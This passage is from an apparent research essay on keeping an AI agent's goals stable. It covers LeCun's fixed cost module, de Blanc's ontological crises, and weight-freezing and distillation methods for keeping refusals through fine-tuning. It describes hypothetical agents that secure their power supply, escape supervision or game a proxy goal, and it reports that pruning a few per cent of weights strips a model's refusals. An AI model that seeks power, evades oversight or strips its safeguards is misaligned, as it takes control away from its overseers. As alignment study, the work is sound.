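In both designs, the fixed part controls behavior jointly with parts that can change. If the delivery robot's battery often runs flat after people in the corridor stop it for a chat, for example, its critic may learn to assign a high cost to being near people. The planner will then keep the robot away from them, perhaps even when its battery is full. In effect, the robot has acquired a goal of avoiding people, although the hash of its intrinsic cost module hasn't changed since it left the factory.

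LeCun's design deliberately allows the critic to change. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, say that these changes represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. An agent that could not absorb any of these influences would be hard to live with. But much of what people ordinarily call a person's values comes from culture and other people, so the design puts a good part of the goal in the component that learning can change.

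There is a second opening inside the fixed part itself. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate drives:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

The drives are immutable, but another module, the configurator, adjusts their weights u so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals at different times. Suppose that pushing through a crowd scores 5 for human discomfort and 1 for energy use, while a detour scores 0 and 4, and the agent picks the route with the lower weighted total. With both weights at 1, it takes the detour, which totals 4 against 6. If the weight on discomfort is halved, it pushes through the crowd, which now totals 3.5 against 4. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to construct and train the configurator among the open questions. A checksum on the drives would not detect a change in how the configurator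 balances them, so a designer who wanted to preserve the goal would also have to fix that balance, or at least limit it.

Some actions bypass the cost module. Planning is slow, so in LeCun's design the agent trains a fast policy to imitate the results of planning, much as a practised driver changes gear without thinking. The fast policy picks an action directly from the current state, without using the world model or the cost module. If it has learned to choose badly, the fixed module can detect the harm only after the agent has acted.

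People show the same gap. Adults change their religion or politics without, as far as anyone knows, any matching change in the brainstem. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals such as "I want to get out of debt", which come from a complicated interaction between the drives and what a person has learned. His example is a hunger striker, whose wishes for food and freedom both ultimately come from innate drives. Nobody could have predicted the hunger strike from a list of those drives. The human case is an imperfect test, because the drives themselves change somewhat with age, but it suggests that a stable source of reward is compatible with very large changes in what someone pursues.

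One good reply from defenders of the design is that the fixed signal keeps correcting the learned part. If the robot goes near people with a full battery, nothing bad happens, its critic's prediction comes down, and the odd aversion fades. An ordinary network that stops training on its original task gets no such correction. But the robot has to go near people for this to work, and its critic's error gives it a reason to stay away. The correction also comes after the action, which is too late when the action can't be undone.

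Another reply is to rely less on the critic. In LeCun's design, the critic predicts long-term outcomes so that the agent can run its world model less, since running it takes a lot of computation. With enough computing power, an agent could simulate each plan further ahead and use the intrinsic cost to score the predicted outcome directly. The fixed module would then have more influence over the agent's choices. However, decisions would be slower and would depend more on long-range predictions, which come from a learned world model and may be wrong.

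Separate modules may also make drift easier to find. Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that researchers who could interpret a trained critic might connect the designers' intentions to the agent's motivations without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. In the comments, he added that it helps to know which numbers make up the critic and which make up the world model, even if no one can interpret either set. A commenter objected that these labels could mislead, because the actor and the critic might each build its own world model, and the part labelled as the world model might come to encode values.

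### What to put in the module

Even a module that controlled everything would preserve only what its designers had managed to write into it. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would reliably produce a capable AI system that people could control or that cared about them. LeCun briefly suggests some ingredients, but Byrnes argues that several of them would make matters worse. An agent that dislikes hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it. An agent driven by curiosity has a reason to escape supervision if people don't give it enough new things to explore. Removing those drives wouldn't solve the problem, he says, partly because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and partly because almost any strong motivation gives an agent some reason to seek power and avoid interference.

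LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes tried to work out what this would mean in practice:

1. People watch video from a robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether a human is in pain.
2. The designers combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it.
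3. They train a network to predict the score for any frame.
4. They freeze that network and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

This is a very literal version of a values file, and a hash could be used to check it for changes indefinitely, but Byrnes expects it to fail. A room full of people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the robot for keeping it running, might earn close to the best possible score, with top ratings for joy, company and praise and the lowest for pain. The robot might also find that a doctored film of happy people scores higher than any real scene, and watch it on a loop.

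He traces the trouble to two separate extrapolations. The frozen network has to evaluate scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any that the agent has tried. Both would be risky even if the unfamiliar cases came up at random. But a planner searches for the lowest predicted cost, so it will tend to find cases in which one of the two is badly wrong. As the agent becomes more inventive, it can reach more of these cases, even if the module never changes.

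A simpler goal has the same problem. Byrnes gives the example of an innate drive to increase a particular bank balance, which is easy to code and would probably work well at first. Then the agent becomes competent enough to borrow the money or hack into the bank's website. Its designers would say that it had gone wrong, even though its objective had not changed.

One reader of Byrnes's post on LeCun pointed out that the cost module would receive the world model's internal summary of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the frozen network's guesses less bad, but thought it could make the ratings much harder to collect, because people would have to label the agent's internal representation of a scene. He also wondered how an immutable module could go on reading internal features that keep changing. Another reader proposed starting from a network that had already learned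 to predict video of human body language. Byrnes regarded that as ordinary good practice that would leave the hard part unsolved.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that the task is impossible because value systems are intrinsically complex and mostly implicit. The mechanisms by which an organism tells good from bad evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so no single utility function (a formula that gives every outcome a score) could replace them. LeCun's weighted drives answer part of this objection, since the weights can vary with context. But then much of the value system lies in the weighting, which is outside the fixed module.

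Byrnes, by contrast, has guessed that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, although he thinks nobody knows what those lines are. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because his estimate covers only the innate drives, and on his theory a person's explicit goals also depend on a lifetime of learning. If he is right, the module can be short because most of the goal lies outside it.

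The same complaint applies to a reference copy with the wrong goal, and it is not an objection to preservation itself. Immutability makes a wrong goal more serious, though, because designers usually get complicated things right by correcting them after release, and LeCun's rule against external modification, taken literally, would stop them. If the rule were relaxed so that only the designers could replace the module, the goal would be as stable as their intentions and their control over the replacement process.

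### When the concepts in the goal go out of date

Now suppose that the designers do write down the right goal. They would naturally define it in terms of the system's current model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when the system finds a better model. The paper's example is an agent trained in classical physics, with the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description. The goal is intact, but it refers to things that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model's inventory of what exists.

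A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want an agent to change the outside world, and its inputs are only a proxy for that, which it may learn to manipulate. The steering subsystem's separate senses have the same strength and weakness. A crude detector for dark shapes overhead keeps its meaning whatever the agent learns, but it responds to a kite on a string as it would to a hawk.

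De Blanc instead tries to translate the goal. He works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. Each model has a table T for every action, giving the chance of moving from any state to any other, and a table A giving the chance of each sensor reading in each state. A utility function U assigns a value to each of the old model's states. The agent needs a map φ (phi) that sends each of the new model's states to an old state or a mixture of old states. It then values the new state at the average value of the old states in that mixture, or at the value of the single old state.

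There are many possible maps, so de Blanc needs a way to choose one. His main idea is that each model should be able to stand in for the other. Start in a state of the new model, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what the new model would have predicted by itself. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. With the subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, he looks for the pair of maps that makes this total as small as possible:

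Σ D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sums run over all the actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is zero when the two match. If an outcome is certain and the approximation gives it a 50 per cent chance, D is log 2, or about 0.69.

He tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search program, started from ten random points, looked for the best maps and found several that no small adjustment could improve. The table shows the best of them. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing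 in the third of the original four cells.

| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly. The agent should stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would say. This works partly because the agent can see when it has reached the end. The goal of standing in the third cell had no such landmark. The map changes it into a different goal, with a full preference for one cell and half a preference for another, though this may be a reasonable reading of the old goal.

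The translation also loses some information. When an agent's position is translated from one model to the other and back, an agent that starts in the middle of the corridor's five cells returns to the middle only about 28 per cent of the time. De Blanc describes the result of this round trip as close to the starting point, which is true for the two ends of the corridor.

De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt and acknowledges its limits. It is ad hoc, applies only to finite models with the same sensors and actions, and would take too much computation for a large model. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, new sensors or models that divide time differently. Another problem is that the method chooses a map by how well the two models predict each other. It therefore does nothing to protect a distinction that matters to the designers but makes no difference to the agent's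 predictions, such as whether a patient is truly content or only behaves that way.

People seem to get through such crises. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still wants a table. De Blanc recommends studying how people do this. Byrnes's predictors are one candidate mechanism, since they can attach an old drive to new concepts as a person acquires them. But the predictors learn these attachments, so what the drive attaches to depends on the person's experience.

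After a change of model, the agent's goal is U combined with the translation φ, but the checksum on a values-file covers only U. A faulty translation would redirect the agent while leaving the file unchanged. For practical use, De Blanc suggests doing the translation earlier. Before anyone switched the agent on, the programmer would write the goal for one model that people understand, and a fixed procedure would translate it for every other model the agent might adopt. A hash could then guard the translations too, but the programmer would have to specify in advance the whole family of models that the agent could ever come to believe in.

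## The view that the goal-relevant weights can be frozen inside the network

A values file can only hold a goal that somebody has managed to write down, but training can teach a network good conduct that nobody has defined. A developer can show the network thousands of examples, and the conduct ends up encoded somewhere in the weights. If the developer could then find those weights and stop them from changing, the rest of the network could keep learning.

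Engineers have several ways to freeze chosen weights, and doing so is easier than deciding which weights to freeze. Experiments on choosing them in language models have mostly looked at refusal behaviour, which is only indirect evidence about goals.

### From hard freezes to elastic ones

The strictest method is a hard freeze. The training program computes each gradient step as usual, then sets the change to zero for every protected weight. In the two-unit network from earlier, freezing the first unit keeps w₁ at 1 and a₁ at 2. The same lesson moves only w₂ and a₂, and the output for an input of 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.500925 instead of 0.501425. An operator can hash the frozen weights as a separate block and confirm years later that none has changed. But even in this tiny network, the output changes while the frozen unit still contributes exactly 2 to it.

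Projection is more flexible, and it suits cases where a behaviour depends on a combination of weights. Suppose it depends on the sum of two weights, and a lesson would raise one by 3 thousandths and the other by 1 thousandth. A hard freeze of both would block the lesson completely. Projection removes only the part of the update that changes the sum. If the update is Δ = (3, 1) and the protected direction is d = (1, 1), the corrected update is

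Δ′ = Δ − d × (d·Δ)/(d·d) = (3, 1) − (1, 1) × 4/2 = (1, −1)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Both weights still move, so their hash changes, but their sum stays the same.

Elastic weight consolidation is the gentlest of these methods, because it lets any weight move if the new lesson is worth enough. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to a set of springs. Once the network has learned task A, a spring ties each weight to its value at that point, θ*ᵢ. While the network learns task B, the program minimises the error on B plus a penalty:

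(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, the sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ, the stiffness of the spring, is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's answers on task A depend on that weight. The program estimates it by taking examples from task A, computing how fast the log-probability of each right answer changes as the weight increases, and averaging the squares of these rates. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 images were enough for a stable estimate in its image classifiers.

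The squaring matters because in a trained network the rates for different examples tend to cancel out. A weight with a rate of 3 on one example and −3 on another has an average rate of zero, but its F is 9, since moving it would disturb both answers. A weight with rates of 0.5 and −0.5 has an F of only 0.25. Suppose that task B alone would move each of these weights by one unit, and that its error is half the squared distance from that target. With λ = 1, each weight settles at 1/(1 + F), so the first moves by 0.1 and the second by 0.8.

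The penalty comes from a piece of probability theory. If the data for the two tasks are independent, then

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

Task A appears only in the middle term, so a developer who could store that term would no longer need the old data, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick's team approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrower where F is larger. The logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance. Treating the weights separately loses combinations like the sum in the projection example. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 49 billion billion entries for a model with seven billion weights. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes both versions and notes that the method uses only the diagonal, with one number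 per weight.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. With equally stiff springs, it remembered the first task much better but couldn't learn the second well. With stiffness set by F, it did both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Plain training never got the total above 1, because each new game displaced the last, while agents with the springs learned to play several.

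They then checked whether different tasks relied on different weights. Very similar tasks used largely the same weights throughout the network. Dissimilar tasks used more separate weights in the early layers but still shared the layers near the output. So the network partly separated its tasks, but not into parts that an engineer could remove.

To protect a goal with elastic weight consolidation, a developer would need a first task made of examples that express the goal. The method would then penalize weight changes that worsen performance on those examples, but it would not forbid them, and a large enough gain on a new task could outweigh any such penalty.

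### Finding the weights to protect

Researchers usually look for candidates for freezing by scoring each weight or unit separately for safety and for general usefulness. They then remove the ones that seem to matter only for safety and test which behaviors the network loses.

The two scores are necessary because many of the weights that matter for refusals also matter for language in general. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that a model asked for the steps to commit fraud has to identify the request as one for steps, recognise that fraud is illegal, and compose a suitable reply.

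One of their scores estimates how much the model's error on a set of examples would change if a weight became zero:

score = |weight × slope of the error with respect to that weight|

Researchers scored each weight's importance on harmful requests paired with refusals, and again on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. They then selected the weights that ranked highest for refusals and excluded those that also ranked highly for ordinary answers, which left about 3 per cent of the weights in two Llama-2 chat models. Setting those weights to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from 0 to over 90 per cent, while their general abilities stayed mostly intact.

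Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, score whole units instead of single weights. A unit's score is the variance of its activity across the examples, multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights. The score is low if the unit's activity never varies, because the unit then can't help tell one request from another, or if its outgoing weights are tiny, because it then has little influence on the rest of the network.

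Li and Kim sort units mainly by the difference between the two scores. A unit that scores 2.0 on refusals and 0.3 on ordinary tasks is a good candidate for a safety unit, while one that scores 3.0 and 3.1 is not, even though it matters more for refusals. Units with low scores on both are redundant. To decide where each group ends, they removed different numbers of units and measured how performance changed. The table shows the results without a system prompt, the standing instructions that usually come before a conversation.

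| Units removed | Share of the units | Average score on six ordinary tasks | Harmful instructions not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat: none | – | 58.3% | 18% |
| Safety only | 1.3% | 56.9% | 84% |
| Usefulness only | 13.3% | 42.7% | 48% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct: none | – | 61.2% | 29% |
| Safety only | 1.4% | 57.6% | 93% |
| Usefulness only | 6.8% | 44.4% | 24% |
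| Redundant | 6.6% | 60.8% | 24% |

Removing just over 1 per cent of the units eliminated most refusals and did little other harm. This is good evidence that refusals depend on those units, but it doesn't show that refusals are stored there, because a behaviour can depend on units that don't store it.

The table omits the largest group, the remaining units, which Li and Kim classify as serving both safety and usefulness. These make up about 70 per cent of Llama-2-7B-Chat and, by subtraction, about 85 per cent of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Because they are the units left over after the others were classified, the label is weak evidence of what any one of them does. But the size of the group suggests that most of the network can't be assigned to safety or usefulness alone, as one would expect from distributed encoding.

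Li and Kim propose that the safety-only group is so small because safety training teaches a model to make a yes-or-no choice, to fulfil a request or refuse it, and gives it a few stock ways of refusing. In their account, the model already had the knowledge and reasoning before this training. If they are right, refusal is unusually easy to find and freeze. A goal that guides planning across many situations would need much more than a yes-or-no choice, and could involve far more of the network.

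### What freezing preserved in Li and Kim's experiments

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. Li and Kim trained their models on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions with answers, and on a similar set called Dolly. After training Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, they scored its units again. About two thirds of the safety-only units had become shared, and some shared units now contributed only to usefulness. They concluded that the training had added new skills partly by repurposing units that had supported refusals.

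They then repeated the fine-tuning with some of the units frozen. The milder version froze all the safety-only units plus the shared units that ranked highest for safety, equal to 6 per cent of the network. The stricter version froze all the safety-only and shared units. GPT-4 rated the answers to a set of harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

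| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety units and 6% shared frozen | Safety units and all shared frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, school mathematics | 0.3% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
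| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Alpaca | 18.8% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, school mathematics | 18.8% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 62.8% |

In the best case, Llama-2 trained on Alpaca, the stricter freeze prevented about three quarters of the increase, but the model still gave the worst kind of answer 15 times as often as before. NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses* quotes Li as saying that freezing lets a model "retain the safety characteristics of the original model", which overstates even this result.

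With Llama-3, the same freeze prevented about a fifth of the increase on Alpaca and two fifths on Dolly. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and Kim had limited computing power and applied the freeze only to the first 12 of the model's blocks of layers. They also suspect that Llama-3 is more fragile because it infers the intention behind a harmful request, which leaves more room for error than a flat refusal.

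Mistral did worst. Li and Kim say that a model with weak safety training can't be expected to stay safe under fine-tuning. Weak training explains Mistral's high rate at the start, but not why the rate nearly tripled after fine-tuning on Alpaca with all the safety and shared units frozen. If those units had carried the behaviour, freezing them should have kept the rate about the same.

A frozen model might keep its old behaviour only because it learned less. Li and Kim therefore trained the frozen models for twice as long, so that they fitted the new data at least as well as the ordinary ones. They also compared their results with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves all the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. After LoRA training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful rate of 25.2 per cent (a figure they took from an earlier study),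 which was worse than after ordinary fine-tuning. So changing fewer weights does not in itself preserve refusals. With LoRA, as with the agents that kept notes, the original weights still match their hash while the model refuses harmful requests less often.

The choice of units also affected the result. Another team had recommended freezing nine consecutive layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which hold 28.1 per cent of its weights. Li and Kim froze the same proportion, chosen using their own scores. Measured with a different automatic judge, the harmful rate after Alpaca training was 8.2 per cent with their selection and 12.1 per cent with the nine layers.

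### How much room is left for learning

The milder freeze leaves about 93 per cent of Llama-2-7B-Chat's units trainable. The stricter one leaves about 28 per cent, namely the redundant units and those that serve only usefulness. It would leave about 13 per cent if applied to the whole of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For Llama-2 on Alpaca, reducing the harmful rate from 7.2 to 4.5 per cent therefore meant freezing nearly another two thirds of the network. In a separate test, Li and Kim found that the benefit levelled off once the frozen shared units exceeded about 9 per cent of the network.

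Freezing reportedly did not make the models less useful. Across ten standard tests, Llama-2 averaged 60.7 per cent after training on Alpaca, with or without freezing. Llama-3 averaged 69.2 per cent after ordinary training on Dolly and 69.7 per cent with freezing. Before training, the two models had averaged 60.0 and 69.8 per cent, so the training barely changed these scores. The results show that freezing did no extra damage to old skills, but they are weak evidence that a mostly frozen network can learn something new and difficult.

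In another experiment, Li and Kim took an earlier Llama model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, froze everything except its redundant units, which made up about 20 per cent of the network, and trained it on Alpaca. It then followed instructions at least as well as a fully trained version and did better at school mathematics. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it rose only from 32.2 to 33.7 per cent, while full training reached 37.8. Training a fifth of the network was enough to change how the model responded, but apparently not to produce all the gains of full training.

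Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, go further and train only 10 per cent of the weights. They choose that tenth with a different score:

score = |σ × slope of S with respect to the weight|

S is the average probability, as estimated by a judge model, that the network's replies to harmful requests are safe. The slope shows how S responds to a small change in the weight, and σ, the weight's standard deviation, is an estimate of how far training is likely to move the weight. The slope can't be calculated directly, because the network writes one definite word at a time and words can't change gradually. The team therefore replaces each word with a smooth blend of possible words, so that the judge model's estimate can change by small amounts.

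To check the score, they added random noise to the top-scoring 1 per cent of weights in Llama-3-8B. The success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test rose from 15.3 to 59.1 per cent. It rose only to 15.6 per cent when they added noise to a random 1 per cent of weights, and to 37.6 per cent when they added it to weights picked by the slope score that Wei's team had used.

They froze the 90 per cent of weights with the highest scores and trained the rest on new tasks for 1,000 steps. On a news-sorting task, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 78.0 to 90.5 per cent, while its HarmBench rate went from 15.0 to 15.8. They also trained a control model, updating a random tenth of its weights. It learned the task almost as well, at 89.8 per cent, but its HarmBench rate rose to 25.4. Both models had the same number of trainable weights, so the difference must come from which weights were trained.

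The pattern held for three models and three tasks. HarmBench rates rose by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and rates on WildJailbreak, a test with disguised requests, rose by between 1.7 and 2.0. Qi and colleagues summarise this as a safety loss within 1 per cent, which is about right for plain requests but slightly understates the loss for disguised ones. This is the strongest result in favour of freezing, but it covers a short period of training on tasks that the models could already do fairly well. An agent that learned for years under the same rule would have to fit all its new knowledge into the same tenth of its weights, or keep choosing a new tenth and rely on the scores to stay accurate.

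Those scores also depend on the design of the network. The sensitive weights were concentrated in the middle layers of ordinary language models, but mostly in the later layers of mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of many specialised parts. Anyone who wants to freeze these weights therefore has to identify them again for each kind of model.

### Restricting the direction of change

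Projection methods need a direction to protect. Developers of open models often publish both a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned model, trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights gives an obvious candidate, the "alignment direction" d.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model's weights could be moved before its refusals broke down. The weights could move between 13 and 67 times as far along the alignment direction, depending on the model, as along a direction obtained by training on harmful examples. The paper describes safety as a narrow valley with the alignment direction running along its floor.

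Their method adds a penalty for leaving the valley. They split each update ΔW into a part along d and a part at right angles to it:

C = d (dᵀd)⁻¹ dᵀ

total error = error on the new task + λ ‖(I − C) ΔW‖²

C picks out the part along the alignment direction, and I − C picks out the rest. The method penalizes all movement except along the alignment direction, whereas the projection example at the start forbade movement along the protected direction and allowed all other movement. The method is also softer than a projection, since a useful enough update can outweigh the penalty.

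The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the training data. On average, ordinary fine-tuning produced unsafe answers to 35.5 per cent of new harmful requests, and the penalty reduced this to 6.9 per cent. Average performance on the tasks rose slightly, from 63.1 to 65.6 per cent. For comparison, they penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, and the rate of unsafe answers stayed high. The method still helped, but less, when they assumed no base model was available and estimated the harmful direction from examples.

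It is less clear why the penalty works. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates lie almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. But random updates were also close to a right angle, with a cosine of about 0.0085, because most directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given one. The penalty therefore falls on much harmless learning too, and part of its effect may come from keeping the weights near where they started. The alignment direction also includes everything that changed between the base and aligned models, such as tone and format as well as refusals, so it only loosely represents values.

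An older method, Safe LoRA, uses the same two models but is applied after fine-tuning. It compares each layer's update with that update's projection onto the alignment directions, and substitutes the projection where the two differ too much. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that this can greatly reduce accuracy. For a Llama model with eight billion weights, the safest version of the method reduced harmful answers after mathematics training from 6.9 to 2.5 per cent, but also cut accuracy from 68.5 to 49.7 per cent. A version chosen for accuracy kept it at 67.8 per cent, with 3.2 per cent harmful answers. For one Qwen model trained on science questions, the method made both safety and accuracy worse.

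The same study gives some reason to doubt all the harmful-response rates reported in this field. After mathematics training, the Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge often marked these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that harmful rates generally rose in the first rounds of training and fell in later ones, so a short experiment can measure a model when its rate is highest. Differences of a few percentage points are therefore weak evidence that one freezing method is safer than another.

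### Why freezing failed in 2024

Wei and colleagues also tried freezing the weights they had found, but this protected the model only against minor changes. Cheap fine-tuning still broke its refusals, and according to Li and Kim, as few as 50 examples from Alpaca were enough. Wei and colleagues suggested that training may build new pathways that bypass the old safety mechanism.

Li and Kim attribute their better results to two differences in technique. They freeze whole units, which are closer to the functional parts of a network, while Wei's team froze scattered individual weights. They also rank units across the entire network, while Wei's team searched each layer separately. Both explanations are plausible, but the two studies differ in so many ways that comparing them doesn't show how much either difference matters.

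The most important difference is probably which weights they froze. Wei's team excluded every weight that was also important for ordinary tasks. That makes sense for finding weights whose removal damages only safety, but the remaining weights still depend on shared ones to recognise a harmful request, and further training can change those shared weights. Li and Kim froze some or all of the shared units as well. Their comparison with a method by Zhao and colleagues (2025) also suggests that this matters. That method froze only 0.4 per cent of Llama-2-7B-Chat, excluding neurons needed for general language. After training on Alpaca, the model failed to refuse 5.2 per cent of the harmful instructions in one test, compared with 5.3 per cent with no freezing and 3.0 per cent with Li and Kim's milder freeze. They argue that the smallest set of units whose removal destroys safety is often too small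 to maintain it.

The studies also set different standards for success. Wei's team asked whether freezing could stop someone from removing the refusals by fine-tuning, and found that it couldn't. Li and Kim asked whether it reduced the damage, and found that it did. Every frozen model in their main tests still became less safe, and in that respect their results agree with the older finding. Reducing the damage has some value for a system that drifts by accident, but less if the system's work keeps rewarding it for abandoning its goal, because training would then keep pushing in the same direction, much as a deliberate attacker would.

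In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) responded to the failure of freezing by repairing the network after fine-tuning. They keep a reference model with strengthened safety training and identify the parts of it that matter most for refusals. After fine-tuning, they compare those parts with the same parts of the new model, layer by layer, and copy the reference values into the layers that have changed most. They tested this on a task of judging whether film reviews were positive, with harmful examples making up between 1 and 30 per cent of the training data. The average rate of harmful responses fell from 61.1 to 22.8 per cent, and accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 95 per cent. The procedure resets only selected weights, which then have to work with others that fine-tuning has changed.

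## The view that behaviour should be held constant while the weights move

Unlike freezing and repair, the fourth view does not assume that certain weights carry the goal. If a goal is what a system steers towards across situations, it shows in the network's behaviour, which many different sets of weights can produce. An operator should therefore preserve the network's input–output function on the cases that matter for the goal, and let the weights change freely as the network learns.

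The two-unit network shows why this view is attractive. It gives 0.5 for an input of 1 and 0 for an input of −1, because neither unit responds to negative numbers. Suppose the robot it controls has to learn to approach −1 without changing how it treats 1. The weights w₁ = 1, a₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −1 and a₂ = 0.7 achieve this. The output for −1 becomes 0.7, and the output for every positive input stays the same. Three of the four weights have changed, and the second unit now responds to negative inputs instead of positive ones. The network could not have learned this with the first unit frozen. That unit contributes 2 to the output for 1, so the second would have to keep subtracting 1.5 and could never respond to −1.

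### Replay, distillation and a penalty on divergence

Ordinary training is unlikely to find such weights by itself, because lessons about −1 contain no information about what an input of 1 should produce. Replay supplies that information by storing examples from earlier tasks and mixing them with the new ones, so a step that would spoil an old answer also raises the error on an old example. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, calls replay the most direct way to reduce forgetting. Its main drawbacks are the storage it needs and, where the old examples contain personal data, the risk to privacy. Some versions generate imitations of old examples instead of keeping the originals. To protect a goal, the stored examples would have to pair situations with the conduct that the goal requires.

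In distillation, the operator runs a reference copy of the network on an input, records the probability it gives to each possible output, and trains the working network to reproduce those probabilities. The probabilities carry more information than a single right answer because they also show how likely the copy was to give each of the other outputs. Since the copy supplies the answers, the inputs need no labels. A common version, Learning without Forgetting, runs the copy on the new task's inputs, so it needs no data from earlier tasks.

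In practice, the training program adds the disagreement between the two networks to the error it is trying to reduce:

total error = error on the new task + λ × average over x of D(p_ref(x) ‖ p_θ(x))

Here p_ref(x) stands for the reference copy's probabilities on input x and p_θ(x) for those of the working network with its current weights θ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and λ sets the price of disagreement. Suppose the copy refuses a request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. If the working network has slipped to 0.8 and 0.2, then

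D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037

If it has slipped to 0.5 and 0.5, D is about 0.37, ten times as much. Many programs first flatten both sets of probabilities so that the less likely options count for more. With a common setting, 88 and 12 per cent become 73 and 27.

Elastic weight consolidation also adds a penalty, but on movement of the weights, so it would penalise the harmless rearrangement in the two-unit network. Under either method, a hash can confirm that the reference copy is intact, but it can't show that the network being trained has kept its behaviour. An intact copy only helps if it is the original, and Learning without Forgetting makes a fresh copy before each new task, so any error the network has already picked up becomes part of the next reference.

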